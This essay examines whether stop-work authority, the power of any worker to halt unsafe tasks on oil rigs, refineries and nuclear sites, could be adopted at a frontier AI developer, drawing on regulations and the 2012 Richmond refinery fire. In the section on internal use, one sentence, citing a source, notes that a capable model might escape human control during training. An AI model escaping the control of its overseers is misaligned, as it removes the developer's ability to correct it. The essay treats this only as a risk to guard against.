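# Giving Every Employee at a Frontier AI Developer the Power to Stop Unsafe Work

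## What stop-work authority is and what an AI developer would be copying

Stop-work authority is the power of any worker to halt a task or operation they believe is unsafe, including other people's work. Many companies in oil, gas and construction give it to everyone on a site, contractors as well as staff, and US offshore rules require it. Whether it could work at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, depends first on what the company would copy.

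In an ordinary case from offshore drilling, a crew working for the oil company Chevron was about to move heavy equipment between ships by crane. The crew had made the usual checks of the cargo list, the hazards and the equipment's certificates, but the crane operator looked at the load and the list, was not sure about the load, and stopped. The crew measured the load again and recalculated its weight, which came out a bit over, though still well within what the crane could lift. They repositioned the load and lifted it, and Chevron later commended the operator. Jeff Lehrmann, president of Chevron Canada Resources, told this story to the Canadian parliament's Standing Committee on Natural Resources (*RNNR Committee Meeting*, 2011). He added that people had used the power more than 400 times on a single well off Newfoundland in the summer of 2010, often because a worker was unclear about the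 task or about who was doing what. Lehrmann had reason to tell a reassuring story, since he was speaking less than a year after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, but the operator's stop is still typical in being small, quick and based on a doubt.

Written stop-work policies commonly have four steps: stop, notify, correct and resume. *Stop Work Policy & Program* (Lavoie, 2017) sets them out for staff, contractors and visitors at the Kitt Peak observatory in Arizona. Anyone who notices an unsafe condition, or a lack of understanding that could end badly, speaks to the people at risk. Lavoie suggests opening with "I am using my stop work authority because…" so that nobody mistakes it for advice. If nobody is in immediate danger and a supervisor is at hand, the person goes through the supervisor instead. All work on the task then stops immediately. Next, everyone affected and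 their supervisor must be told of the stop, and they make the area as safe as they can. *Stop Work Authority* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2019) gives the same first two steps for employers in general.

Correction starts with a conversation about what the problem is. If there is none because the caller did not know some fact about the job, Lavoie writes, the crew should thank the caller and carry on. A stop called in good faith that review finds unnecessary is a mistaken stop. If the problem is real, the crew fixes it to the satisfaction of everyone affected. If they cannot settle it on the spot, the work stays suspended and the observatory's director has the last word. Anyone can call a stop, but the power to restart work is deliberately limited to a few people. A supervisor, the safety manager or the project manager must sign a form, and one signature is enough. The person who called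 the stop signs the record of it but does not authorise the restart.

The same sequence holds when the stakes are higher. The Department of Energy's *Hanford Contractor Applauded for Action to Dispose of Potentially Hazardous Chemical* (2024) describes a case from February 2024 at Hanford, a former US nuclear weapons site in Washington State. A laboratory worker packing old chemicals for disposal noticed crystals in a vial, a sign that the contents might have reacted with air. The worker stopped, left the area and told the operations managers, who cleared the neighbouring rooms and called the fire department. A bomb disposal unit took the vial away, and the laboratory was back at work within hours. The worker did not have to prove that the vial was dangerous, or know how dangerous it was, before stopping.

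### Reports, refusals and emergency buttons

Reporting a concern is the nearest thing to a stop that AI companies already offer their staff. Reporting is useful, but the person who reports a problem leaves the decision to someone else, and the work continues in the meantime. For instance, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to a process through which staff could anonymously tell a designated officer that the company might be breaking its own safety rules. A public appeal also leaves the decision to someone else and doesn't stop the work. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes an open letter of July 2026 in which senior staff at the largest companies urged the US government to slow AI development until safety and security measures could catch up.

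The right to refuse is narrower than stop-work authority because it covers only a person's own dangerous task. Under the procedure at SLAC, a US national physics laboratory, workers may decline an assignment that they reasonably believe carries an imminent risk of death or serious harm, and may also stop work when they discover a serious hazard. A manager might respond to a refusal by finding someone more willing, but a corporate safety manager quoted in Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* says that after a stop the employer cannot simply swap in another worker and has to find the cause of the hazard. According to the magazine, US workers who stop other people's jobs lack the legal protection they have when they refuse their own.

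Finally, an emergency button is a piece of equipment that cuts the power. The crane operator didn't need one to stop work, and having one doesn't settle who may press it, on what grounds, or who decides that the machine can start again. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product for stopping AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. An operator can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A developer could have an excellent switch of this kind and still let only two people use it.

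The best-known relative of stop-work authority is the cord along Toyota's assembly lines. Toyota UK's *Andon* explains that any worker who notices a threat to vehicle quality can pull the cord to summon a team leader, and that the line pauses only if they cannot solve the problem in the time the car spends at that workstation. According to a 1992 company booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the line runs on to the next fixed position before it halts. The cord is therefore mainly a tool for quality, and it leaves time to avert a stop, whereas on a drill ship the work stops before anyone discusses the problem.

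### How a developer makes, tests and releases a model

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from data instead of following instructions written by a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages, which overlap and repeat in practice. Before training, developers collect, filter and organise text, images and other material. Data workers, who usually work for a supplier, do much of this work. They write, label or rate the material used to train and check models.

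The next step is the training run, the computation in which the model learns. Pre-training, the first and largest run, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers design the run and engineers keep it going. Some developers use another company's computers, in which case some of the people who keep the chips running work for a contractor. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. Developers then shape it for use through smaller rounds of training, called post-training. The model might learn from example answers or from a reward for outputs that people prefer, and data workers again supply many of the examples and judgements.

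Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model does what they want. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do or how it behaves, and developers use the results when deciding on further training or release. Some evaluations measure ordinary skill, while others check for dangers, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Safety staff and researchers run many of these tests. Red-teamers, who may be employees or outsiders, try to make the model fail or cause harm so that the company can fix the flaw.

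Most of the large developers have also published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which results call for which safeguards and who decides. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include evaluations during training, before release and after release, and conditions under which the company would halt a release or development itself. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review that covers how the company selects outside reviewers and what access they get.

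A finished or nearly finished model can go into use in two ways. In internal use, the company's own staff use it for tasks such as writing code or doing research, which can begin well before anyone outside has heard of the model. In a public release, customers use it through an app or a programming interface, or download it. Engineers and safety staff then watch for problems and update the system. Safety also matters before release. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that someone could steal a model, or the developer's own staff could misuse it, while it is only in internal use, and that a sufficiently capable model might escape human control before its training is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outsiders know especially little about internal use.

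All of this work can be stopped. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. That decision came from the top of the company, whereas stop-work authority would let people much further down initiate a stop. Hastings-Woodhouse also floats this idea for the technical staff of a government-run project.

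### What does not carry over easily

On a worksite, the evidence of danger tends to be where the work is. A rigger, for example, can see a frayed rope. *Job stopped safely* (2023), from the marine contractors' trade association IMCA, describes a training class in which a student asked about the load limit of a half-inch eye-nut, the fitting that joins the lifting chain to the load. Somebody looked it up and found a note that the fitting was for straight pulls only, but the plan had the chains pulling at a 60-degree angle. The class lifted something else. The student had no seniority or special access, and needed neither to raise the question. Sometimes a hazard is visible even from another vessel. In IMCA's *Positive* (2023), the officer on watch on a supply ship pumping fuel to a rig noticed welding on the rig's deck, and the ship stopped the transfer.

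At an AI developer, the warning sign is more likely to be an evaluation result, such as a score or a test transcript, that most staff never see. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that risks "will first be known to technical teams working directly with models". An engineer who maintains the servers would learn nothing from looking at them, because the hardware looks the same whether or not the model on it is harmless.

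Stop-work authority can also work for hazards people can't see. In March 2017 a worker at Hanford questioned whether a contractor was properly applying its controls on beryllium, a metal whose fine particles can cause an incurable lung disease. The worker's order stopped all work in the radioactive waste tank farms that required those controls, along with any intrusive work there, until managers met the worker and the job resumed the next day (Associated Press, 2017). This looks much closer to the AI case, because the worker was questioning a safety programme rather than reporting a broken part. But to raise such a doubt, a person has to know something about what the programme requires and how the company is carrying it out. An employee at an AI developer who has seen neither the evaluations nor the safeguards they are supposed to trigger is in a worse position to do this than the Hanford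 worker was.

The usual advice to stop when unsure raises a related problem. API's *Stop Work Authority*, a guidance page from the US oil and gas trade body, tells workers to stop and ask questions "when in doubt", and Lehrmann described Chevron's rule similarly. This is sensible on a drill ship, where workers can resolve a doubt about a load by re-measuring it. Doubt about how a new model will behave is far more common and far harder to resolve, even for the people who run the tests. If any doubt were enough, somebody could justify stopping almost any training run. An AI developer's policy would have to specify what sort of doubt counts, which again depends on what people can see.

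The other difficulty is that "every employee" covers fewer people than stop-work authority does in the industries an AI developer would be copying. Chevron's rule covers contractors and business partners. The Department of Energy's *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors* extends the authority to every worker on the site "regardless of employer". IMCA's *Crew member stopped unsafe cargo operations* (2021) describes a ship's second officer who halted a third party's lift because the wire had no colour code and the cargo box had no valid certification marks. He asked the client's lifting supervisor for proof that the gear was sound, got none, and the cargo stayed on the quay.

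People the developer doesn't employ likewise do much of the work that might reveal a danger in an AI model. A data worker may read a model's worst answers all day, and an outside red-teamer tries to provoke them. A policy that covered only employees would leave both out. But the second officer could see the whole lift and speak directly to the man in charge of it, while a data worker at a supplier may see only a small batch of answers and have no contact at the developer they could tell to stop.

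## What the rules in oil, gas and construction grant

US law comes closest to a universal stop power on oil and gas platforms in federal waters, where everyone can stop work, whoever employs them. Elsewhere the law mostly grants something narrower, such as a right to decline one's own task or a power to stop work held by one trained or elected person. An AI developer could copy any of these rules and call the result stop-work authority, so the exact terms matter.

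### The US offshore rule

The offshore power to stop work comes from two short sections of the Code of Federal Regulations, 30 CFR 250.1930 and 250.1931. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling, published them in April 2013 and gave companies until June 2014 to comply. *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), published in the Federal Register, gives BSEE's reasons. For years BSEE's predecessor had only encouraged companies to run a safety management system based on an industry standard, and in 2009 it proposed requiring just four parts of one. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, it required the whole system. The 2013 rule added stop-work authority as part of a second round of changes, which addressed safety concerns the 2010 rule had missed.

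The current text of eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems* requires the operator, the company that runs the platform or rig, to have procedures that give its personnel the power to stop work. Workers therefore hold this power under their company's procedures, and the government makes the company adopt and follow them. Independent auditors check the operator's whole safety programme every three years, and BSEE can fine an operator that falls short. If an AI developer adopted such a policy voluntarily, nobody would check its compliance unless the company arranged it.

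"All personnel" means the operator's own employees and its contracted workers. The regulations exempt caterers and cleaners from some of the requirements on choosing contractors, but the definition of personnel has no such exception, so a cook appears to have the authority to stop a crane lift. The rule gives personnel the "responsibility" to stop work as well as the authority, so someone who sees a serious danger and keeps quiet has arguably failed in a duty.

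Personnel may stop work, or decline a task, when "an imminent risk or danger exists". The rule defines this as any condition or activity in the workplace that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone or to do significant harm to the environment, including land, air, mineral deposits, the sea and the coast. The danger doesn't have to threaten the person who stops the job or any other worker, and BSEE's explanation mentions danger to the public. This suits an AI developer better than a rule limited to workers' own safety would, because most of the people a dangerous model might harm are outside the company.

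Despite the word "imminent", the definition contains no time limit. A condition counts if it could reasonably be expected to cause serious harm. This seems to include slow dangers, such as a corroding pipe or, by analogy, a model that would do harm only after its release. That is a generous reading, though, and a company could fairly reply that the word "imminent" must have some effect. Anyone who uses the definition for AI should state which reading they intend.

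The rule is less clearly lenient about mistakes. It grants the power when a danger exists, rather than when a worker believes one does, so a worker who stops a safe job might seem to have acted without authority. But the clause on restarting allows for a finding that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists", which suggests that the drafters expected some mistaken stops. The word "reasonably" in the definition also helps a worker who had good grounds. A company policy could avoid the problem by giving the power to anyone who reasonably believes there is a danger.

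Several commenters on the draft rule objected that most offshore operations carry some danger, which companies manage with barriers and controls. They wanted to limit the power to danger that is also "significant". BSEE declined because significance is hard to quantify, but it added that operators have flexibility to decide which activities and risks their stop-work programme needs to address. An operator could use that flexibility to leave whole categories of risk out of the programme, even though the power is supposed to let everyone stop anything dangerous. A policy at an AI developer could fail in the same way if it covered electrical hazards in the data centre but not risks from the model.

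Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately. The rule makes no exception for rank, so a contractor's newest worker can halt a job that a manager is running. The person in charge of the work must then make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, since stopping abruptly can be dangerous if, for example, a load is hanging in the air. According to the Federal Register, the power covers only the specific task or activity that poses the danger, so stopping one lift doesn't shut down the platform. The person who called the stop should talk to co-workers, supervisors or safety representatives and try to resolve the problem.

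That person has no say in the restart. Work may resume when the person on the facility with ultimate work authority determines that there is no danger or that it has passed. Ultimate work authority is the power to make final decisions about activities and operations on the facility, and only one person can hold it at a time. The operator may assign it to a named individual or to a position, which simplifies crew changes. Everyone aboard must know who holds it, including when it passes to somebody else. If a mobile rig is drilling over a fixed platform, one person must hold this authority over both. In an emergency, the holder may take whatever action they judge most effective.

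One commenter suggested that the task's immediate supervisor would be better placed to restart it. BSEE disagreed because the holder of ultimate work authority is responsible for safety and operations on the whole facility. It also rejected a request to let the holder be elsewhere when a crew visits a platform that nobody lives on. The person who restarts the job therefore has to be on the facility, and faces much the same danger as the crew if the decision is wrong. An AI developer could easily name one person to decide on restarts, but that person would be at no more risk from a dangerous model than anyone else. They would also have the same conflict of interest as the offshore holder, because someone responsible for operations has a reason to want the work to continue.

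The rule requires the operator to put the decision to resume work in writing as soon as practicable, but neither section requires a record of who stopped the job or why. The operator must also keep records of training and of reviews of the procedure for two years. A company that wanted to know whether its stop power worked would need to record more than this.

The rules give more attention to training. New personnel learn the stop-work procedure at orientation, and it must be reviewed at every meeting that focuses on safety. A standard statement about it also goes into every job safety analysis, which lists the steps of a job, the hazards of each step and the precautions against them. The crew's supervisor prepares the analysis, and everyone taking part in the job signs it. An offshore worker thus has both the power to stop the job and a written list of what might justify stopping it. If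 AI developers copied the power without a similar list, employees would find it much harder to use.

Some commenters wanted the whole scheme to stay voluntary, pointing out that in past accidents workers had hesitated to stop the job for fear of reprisal. BSEE replied that a mandatory programme was necessary to promote safety and make everyone aware of their responsibility. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because workers who have been given a power and trained in it may still be too afraid to use it.

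The two sections had not changed by August 2026. In June 2026 BSEE amended several neighbouring sections through the Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), which updated the industry standards the regulations cite. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a larger revision of the safety management rules. Its description of the revision covers cybersecurity, audits and a newer edition of the main industry standard, but does not mention stop-work authority.

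### Refusing one's own task

Most US workers have only a narrow right to refuse dangerous work. Under 29 CFR 1977.12, a federal regulation from 1973, an employer may not punish an employee who in good faith refuses to face a dangerous condition and has no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person would have to conclude that there is a real risk of death or serious injury, and too little time to remove the danger through the usual official channels, such as a government inspection. Where possible, the employee must also have asked the employer to correct the condition, without success.

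The Supreme Court upheld this regulation unanimously in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio, a wire-mesh screen hung above the floor to catch parts that fell from overhead conveyors, and maintenance workers sometimes had to step onto it. In June 1974 one of them fell through and died. Less than two weeks later two others, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, refused an order to work on part of the old screen. The foreman told them to clock out without pay for the rest of the shift, and both received written reprimands.

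Whirlpool argued that Congress had considered and dropped a right to walk off dangerous jobs with pay. In response, the Court stressed the regulation's limits. It doesn't require employers to pay people who refuse work. Workers cannot order the employer to fix the hazard, or clear other people out of the dangerous area. Workers who rely on the regulation also risk discipline or dismissal if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

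An engineer worried about an AI model would almost never meet this test, because the danger would rarely be to the engineer or urgent enough. If the engineer refused to work, the training run would continue without them.

California's Labor Code has its own version, as the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026) explains. An employer may not lay off or discharge an employee for refusing work that would violate a safety standard and create a real and apparent hazard to the employee or fellow employees. An employee who loses work this way can sue for the lost wages. This right covers danger to colleagues but still not to the public, and it applies only where a workplace safety standard covers the danger.

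### Who may shut down a process

A missing harness is a personal safety hazard, a visible danger to the people doing a task. Refineries and chemical plants also have process safety hazards, such as a pipe wearing thin from the inside. These lie within a running process, are hard to see and can cause a rare, very large accident. A dangerous capability in an AI model is more like the pipe than the harness, so the rules on process safety may be the closer precedent for a developer. Those rules are also more cautious about who can stop the work.

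The federal process safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, dates from 1992 and covers plants that hold large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. It requires written operating procedures that state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign responsibility for it to "qualified operators", meaning workers who run the equipment rather than the company. The standard gives nobody else on the site the power to shut the process down.

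California adopted its refinery rule in 2017, after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations requires employers to have "effective Stop Work procedures" that let all employees, including contractors' staff, refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. They may also recommend partly or completely shutting down an operation or process because of a process safety hazard, but they make that recommendation to the operator in charge of the unit, who has the power to order the shutdown.

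A likely reason for this split is that shutting down a refinery unit can itself be dangerous. The unit is full of hot, flammable material under pressure, and someone who doesn't run it may not know how to stop it safely. The offshore rule addresses the same problem by letting anyone call the stop and leaving the person in charge to carry it out. Under California's rule, the operator in charge can also decide that no stop is needed, but can shut the unit down without first asking the refinery's managers.

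The California refinery rule also requires employers to document every shutdown and every recommendation to shut down a process, so there should be a record even of recommendations that the operator turned down. Employees and contractors' staff can report hazards anonymously, and the employer must answer written reports within 30 days. Employees and their representatives can also see the documents that the employer produces under the rule, even those that might contain trade secrets, although the employer may require a confidentiality agreement. AI developers will usually have commercial and security reasons to restrict their test results. The rule is a precedent for sharing sensitive safety information under conditions, though evaluation results that could help someone build a weapon would call for stricter conditions.

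The right to refuse dangerous work may seem too obvious to need a regulation. Nick Plurkowski, a leader of a San Francisco Bay Area branch of the United Steelworkers, remarked in LAist on an industry that needs rules stating that "it's okay to refuse work that could lead to your death". The union's description of the rule can go further than its text, which allows most employees only to recommend shutting down a process. In a letter quoted by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, the union's District 12 calls the right to refuse a dangerous task "stop work authority" and also lists an ability for employees "to shut down a process when dangerous conditions are observed".

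The letter supported a bill to put the 2017 provisions on worker participation, including the stop-work procedures, into statute. The oil industry's association had sued over the refinery rule in 2019, and in a 2024 settlement the state's regulators agreed to propose amendments. One would have counted employers as allowing "effective participation" in safety activities if they gave advance notice and considered participants' input. The state's standards board unanimously rejected the changes (Occupational Health & Safety, *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules*, 2026). Gruenberg's *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans* (2026) dates the vote to 18 September. The 2017 text therefore remains in force, but because it is a regulation, a later board could amend it.

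### Crane operators and safety representatives

US law makes it much easier to stop a crane on a construction site than to stop most other work. Under 29 CFR 1926.1418, an operator who has any concern about safety has the authority to stop and turn down loads, and lifting can resume only once a qualified person has found it safe. This threshold is far lower than the one for the right to refuse, which requires a real danger of death. The Chevron crane operator who doubted the weight of a load would have had this authority on a US building site whatever the company's policy.

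The neighbouring sections also require anyone who becomes aware of a safety problem to alert the operator or the signal person by giving a stop or danger signal, and the operator must obey a stop signal whoever gives it. Everyone on the site can therefore stop a lift for a fairly modest reason, although this power covers only the crane. A stop usually causes little disruption, because the pause is short and the load can be checked. A developer might likewise give employees wide powers over steps that can be paused with little disruption, such as switching on a new tool for a model, and ask for better grounds before someone interrupts a large training run.

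Norway and Sweden give safety representatives the power to halt other people's dangerous work. Employees elect the representatives in Norway, while in Sweden the local union normally appoints them. Under section 6-3 of Norway's Working Environment Act, a representative may halt work that puts employees' life or health in immediate danger if there is no other way to avert the danger at once. The representative may stop only as much work as necessary, and must tell the employer about the stop and the reason for it without delay. Chapter 6, section 7 of Sweden's Work Environment Act similarly lets a representative halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger, if the representative has raised the problem with the employer and the employer hasn't fixed it.

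A public authority, the Labour Inspection Authority in Norway or the Work Environment Authority in Sweden, then decides whether the work may continue. No US rule described above takes this decision away from the employer. Under both laws, the representative does not have to pay for the employer's losses if the stop turns out to be mistaken.

The Nordic arrangement is attractive for a company whose evidence of danger is confidential, because staff could choose a few representatives and the company could show them test results that it would not share with everyone. The representatives would have the information and the power to stop work, although colleagues without access would depend on them to notice a problem. The rule that an outside authority decides when work restarts would be harder to copy, because that authority would have to be able to judge a training run at short notice. The Nordic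 laws cover danger to employees, so a developer would also have to add danger to the public as a reason to stop work.

### Wider powers by contract and company policy

The policy at Hanford, the former nuclear weapons site, gives broader grounds for stopping work than any of these laws. Under the November 2013 version, the Department of Energy lets every employee stop work immediately if they believe that conditions endanger the health and safety of workers or the public. Employees may also stop work if conditions, left to continue, could impair the safe operation of a facility, seriously damage it, or lead to a release of radioactive or chemical waste above the permitted limits. The policy relies on the employee's belief and doesn't require the harm to be imminent.

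This breadth helps explain how a worker at Hanford could stop jobs across the tank farms over doubts about the beryllium programme. After a stop, the responsible supervisor must resolve the problem. If that fails, the employee can go to the employer's or the union's safety representative, or to an employee-concerns programme run by the employer or the department. The employee is entitled to have the concern addressed before resuming the work.

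The procedure behind Hanford's policy binds the contractors through their contracts with the department. All the contractors approved it, and the presidents of the site's labour council supported it. A government or a large customer could, in principle, write a similar requirement into its contracts with an AI developer, and the developer could do the same with its suppliers.

Company policies are often at least as broad as Hanford's. Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, tell workers to stop when they are in doubt, and the Kitt Peak observatory extends the power to visitors. The laws are narrower. The offshore rule covers everyone on a facility but requires a serious danger, while the crane rules allow a stop over a lesser concern but apply to only one kind of machine. Other laws let people stop only their own task, or leave the final decision to an operator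 or a representative. The power for anyone to stop any work therefore comes mostly from employers' promises, which employers can narrow or withdraw. An AI developer is free to make the same promise, but it can't assume that regulators in older industries have already tried a power that broad.

| Rule or policy | Who may stop | What | On what grounds | Who restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore rule | All personnel, including contractors | The dangerous task, whoever is doing it | Danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | The person on the facility with ultimate work authority |
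| US federal right to refuse | Any employee | Their own task | Real danger of death or serious injury, with no time for official channels | Nobody needs to, as other people's work continues |
| US process safety standard | Qualified operators | The process | Conditions set out in the plant's emergency procedures | The plant follows its written start-up procedures |
| California refinery rule | The operator in charge of the unit; anyone may recommend it | All or part of an operation or process | A process safety hazard | The stop-work clause names nobody |
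| US construction crane rules | The crane operator, or anyone who gives a stop signal | The lift | A safety concern or problem | After an operator's refusal, a qualified person must find the lift safe |
| Hanford policy | Every employee on the site | Unsafe work | Belief in a danger to people, a facility or the environment | The responsible supervisor resolves the problem |
| Norwegian law | An elected safety representative | As much work as necessary | Immediate danger to employees' life or health | The Labour Inspection Authority decides |
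| Swedish law | A safety representative | The dangerous work | Immediate and serious danger that the employer has not fixed | The Work Environment Authority decides |
| Kitt Peak observatory's own policy | Staff, contractors and visitors | Any task | An unsafe condition, or a lack of understanding that could end badly | A supervisor, the safety manager or the project manager |

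## When workers use the power and when they do not

Chevron's broad stop-work policy covered its refineries as well as its drilling. On 6 August 2012, a leaking pipe burst at its Richmond, California, refinery. Some employees had advised shutting the plant down beforehand, but nobody used the stop-work power to do so. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) gives the fullest account of why. The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate the companies involved.

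### The Richmond refinery fire

At about 3:50 p.m., an operator making routine checks found a puddle 18 inches across at the crude unit, the part of the refinery that first separates crude oil into different products. Oil was dripping from an insulated pipe 14 feet above the ground. The pipe carried light gas oil, which resembles diesel, at nearly 640°F (about 340°C), roughly the temperature at which it can catch fire in air without a spark. The operator could see no way to cut the pipe off from the rest of the unit, so the refinery would have to shut the unit down to stop the flow completely.

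The operator's supervisor and the shift team leader counted about 40 drips a minute. They judged the leak serious but too small to justify a shutdown, and called the refinery's fire department, which taped off an area 20 feet square. Forty people came to the leak that afternoon. Two inspectors told the group that the pipe was corroding, but that recent measurements showed enough metal left to last until 2016. The group concluded that something local, such as rubbing against a support, had probably damaged the pipe, and that a contractor might be able to clamp it. They wanted to see the hole first, which meant taking off the insulation while hot oil was still flowing through the pipe. At about 5:00 the shift team leader had the flow reduced, but the unit kept running.

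The firefighters first pulled at the insulation from the ground with a pike pole, which has a metal hook at the end. The whole pipe moved, so the group decided this was too dangerous and stopped. Tests after the fire suggested that the pole may have pierced the pipe wall. Contractors then built a scaffold, and two firefighters climbed it and began cutting away the metal cover around the insulation. White vapour came out, but they carried on. Then the oil-soaked insulation burst into flames a few feet from them. Hose crews put out the fire, and the two firefighters climbed down. The crews then tried to knock off the remaining insulation with jets of water, and oil began to spray from the pipe. Managers decided to shut the unit down only after the oil began to spray, and a shutdown takes hours.

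A cloud of hot vapour soon engulfed 19 employees, including some standing in the area the company had marked as safe. Several firefighters could see nothing and crawled out along their hoses. The cloud ignited about two minutes after it formed, just after 18 of the employees had escaped. The nineteenth, a firefighter, was inside a fire engine 65 feet from the leak and got out through the flames in full protective clothing. Six employees had minor injuries. The authorities told people in Richmond and two neighbouring communities to stay indoors for more than four hours, and in the following weeks about 15,000 residents sought medical treatment for problems such as chest pain and shortness of breath. Hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

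The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the refinery had time between the first drips and the rupture for an emergency shutdown, or at least to get the liquid out of the pipe. For most of the afternoon, while the leak looked minor, the refinery could still have stopped the unit. By the time everyone agreed that the leak was dangerous, a shutdown could no longer prevent the fire.

### Why nobody stopped the job

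Some of the people who helped remove the insulation told investigators that they had been uncomfortable doing so. One said that the unit should be shut down if nobody could isolate the pipe, but left the decision to the head operator. Another suggested stopping to rethink the job, because the leak might be higher up than the group believed. A manager answered that this was an emergency and the job had to be done immediately. Everyone else seemed to agree, and the employee dropped the matter: "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

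Both employees were right, and both treated their view as advice. Under Chevron's policy, either of them could have stopped the job without persuading anyone. It's less clear whether they would have stopped only the work on the scaffold or the flow of oil too. Stopping only the scaffold work would have removed the immediate trigger for the fire but not the actual danger, which was oil flowing through a badly worn pipe.

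The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that workers at Richmond had successfully used the power to stop work against personal safety hazards. They had stopped colleagues who skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment or took too few precautions at height. The power failed when the problem was a process safety hazard, such as a leak or a vibration, particularly when stopping meant shutting down a unit.

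The Board gives several reasons for this. Workers tend to think such a decision belongs to someone more senior. They also don't want to hold up the job, and they fear reprisals. Groups solving a problem together drift towards agreement, so members keep their doubts to themselves. A worker who spots a missing harness has to correct only one colleague, but a worker at the leak would have had to overrule the managers, inspectors and firefighters who had all looked at the pipe and decided it could stay in service. The policy also asked workers to make this judgement during an emergency, when they had little time to think.

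The people at the leak also lacked important facts. Some firefighters believed the oil was at about 130°F, and the Board's interviews suggest that some of them would have objected to the job if they had known the real temperature. Nobody there knew how thin the pipe was. In 2002 an inspector had found that the section which later burst had lost about a third of its wall. The result went into a note in the inspection database instead of the part used to track corrosion, and nobody measured that section again. The readings that made the pipe look sound came from a neighbouring elbow made of steel that corrodes more slowly. In 2009 Chevron's metallurgists had recommended checking every section of pipes like this one, but the refinery had not done it. More courage at the leak would have helped, but the people with the best reasons to shut down the unit weren't there.

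The Board had already reached a similar view after a fire in February 1999 at Tosco's Avon refinery, also in California, killed four workers and critically injured another while they were replacing a pipe. Tosco's managers said the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The Board answered that this power is desirable but prevents fewer accidents than good planning. Workers have to use it once the job is under way, when the pressure to finish is greatest and idle contractors and equipment are costing money. They may also have to contradict a direct instruction from a supervisor.

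Tosco's defence shows how a company can use a stop power to blame the workers it was meant to protect. To prevent this, the United Steelworkers' guide for its local branches, *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), recommends that contracts prohibit employers from blaming workers who did not stop a job. An AI developer could include the same clause. Without it, the developer could point out after an accident that any of its thousands of employees had been free to object.

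### How often workers step in

Richmond's managers had some warning that people might not use the power. In a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics at the refinery, 95% said people should stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68% said they would do it themselves. By 2010, the share who thought stopping work could get you into trouble had risen from 7% to 12%. Among managers and engineers, the share willing to stop anyone fell from 77% to 64% over the same period, though this drop is less reliable because only 47 of them answered in 2008.

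The best-known figure on how often workers intervene comes from a 2010 survey by the RAD Group, a consultancy. It covered about 2,600 workers, most of them at oil and gas service companies. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which cites the results from the trade magazine *Drilling Contractor*, the workers stepped in directly in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. They held back mainly because they expected the other person to become angry or defensive, or doubted that they could get the person to stop.

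This figure is only a rough guide. It is self-reported, and people may forget the occasions when they did nothing. It can't include unsafe acts that nobody noticed. Someone who went to a supervisor instead of speaking to the colleague might also count as not having stepped in. Most importantly, the survey concerned unsafe acts by other people, which Richmond's workers were relatively good at stopping. It didn't measure how often workers stepped in over process safety hazards, and that rate might well be lower.

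In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) conclude that stopping work depends on procedural, social and technical circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness. In focus groups, workers said they were held back by fear of other people's reactions, disagreement about the risk and doubts about whether others would find them credible. They also said that a specific procedure or a stop-work policy helped, because they could point to it as their reason for stopping.

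For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) drew on three months of fieldwork at a water utility, where the lead researcher interviewed staff and rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all. The crews often stopped work. Operators working alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs to another crew, for example because they needed a bigger team or better equipment, or because the repair would cut off too many customers at dinner time. They didn't think of this as a safety decision, and nobody asked them to justify it. New operators learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade.

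Written requirements led to stops much less often. Crews filled in checklists before hazardous work, and nearly all said some items were impossible to meet. They went ahead anyway, because the next crew would have had the same tools and the same problem. The only checklist requirement that stopped a job was for an observer to watch for trains when a crew worked beside a railway. Stopping was useful there because the utility could make the work safer by sending an observer.

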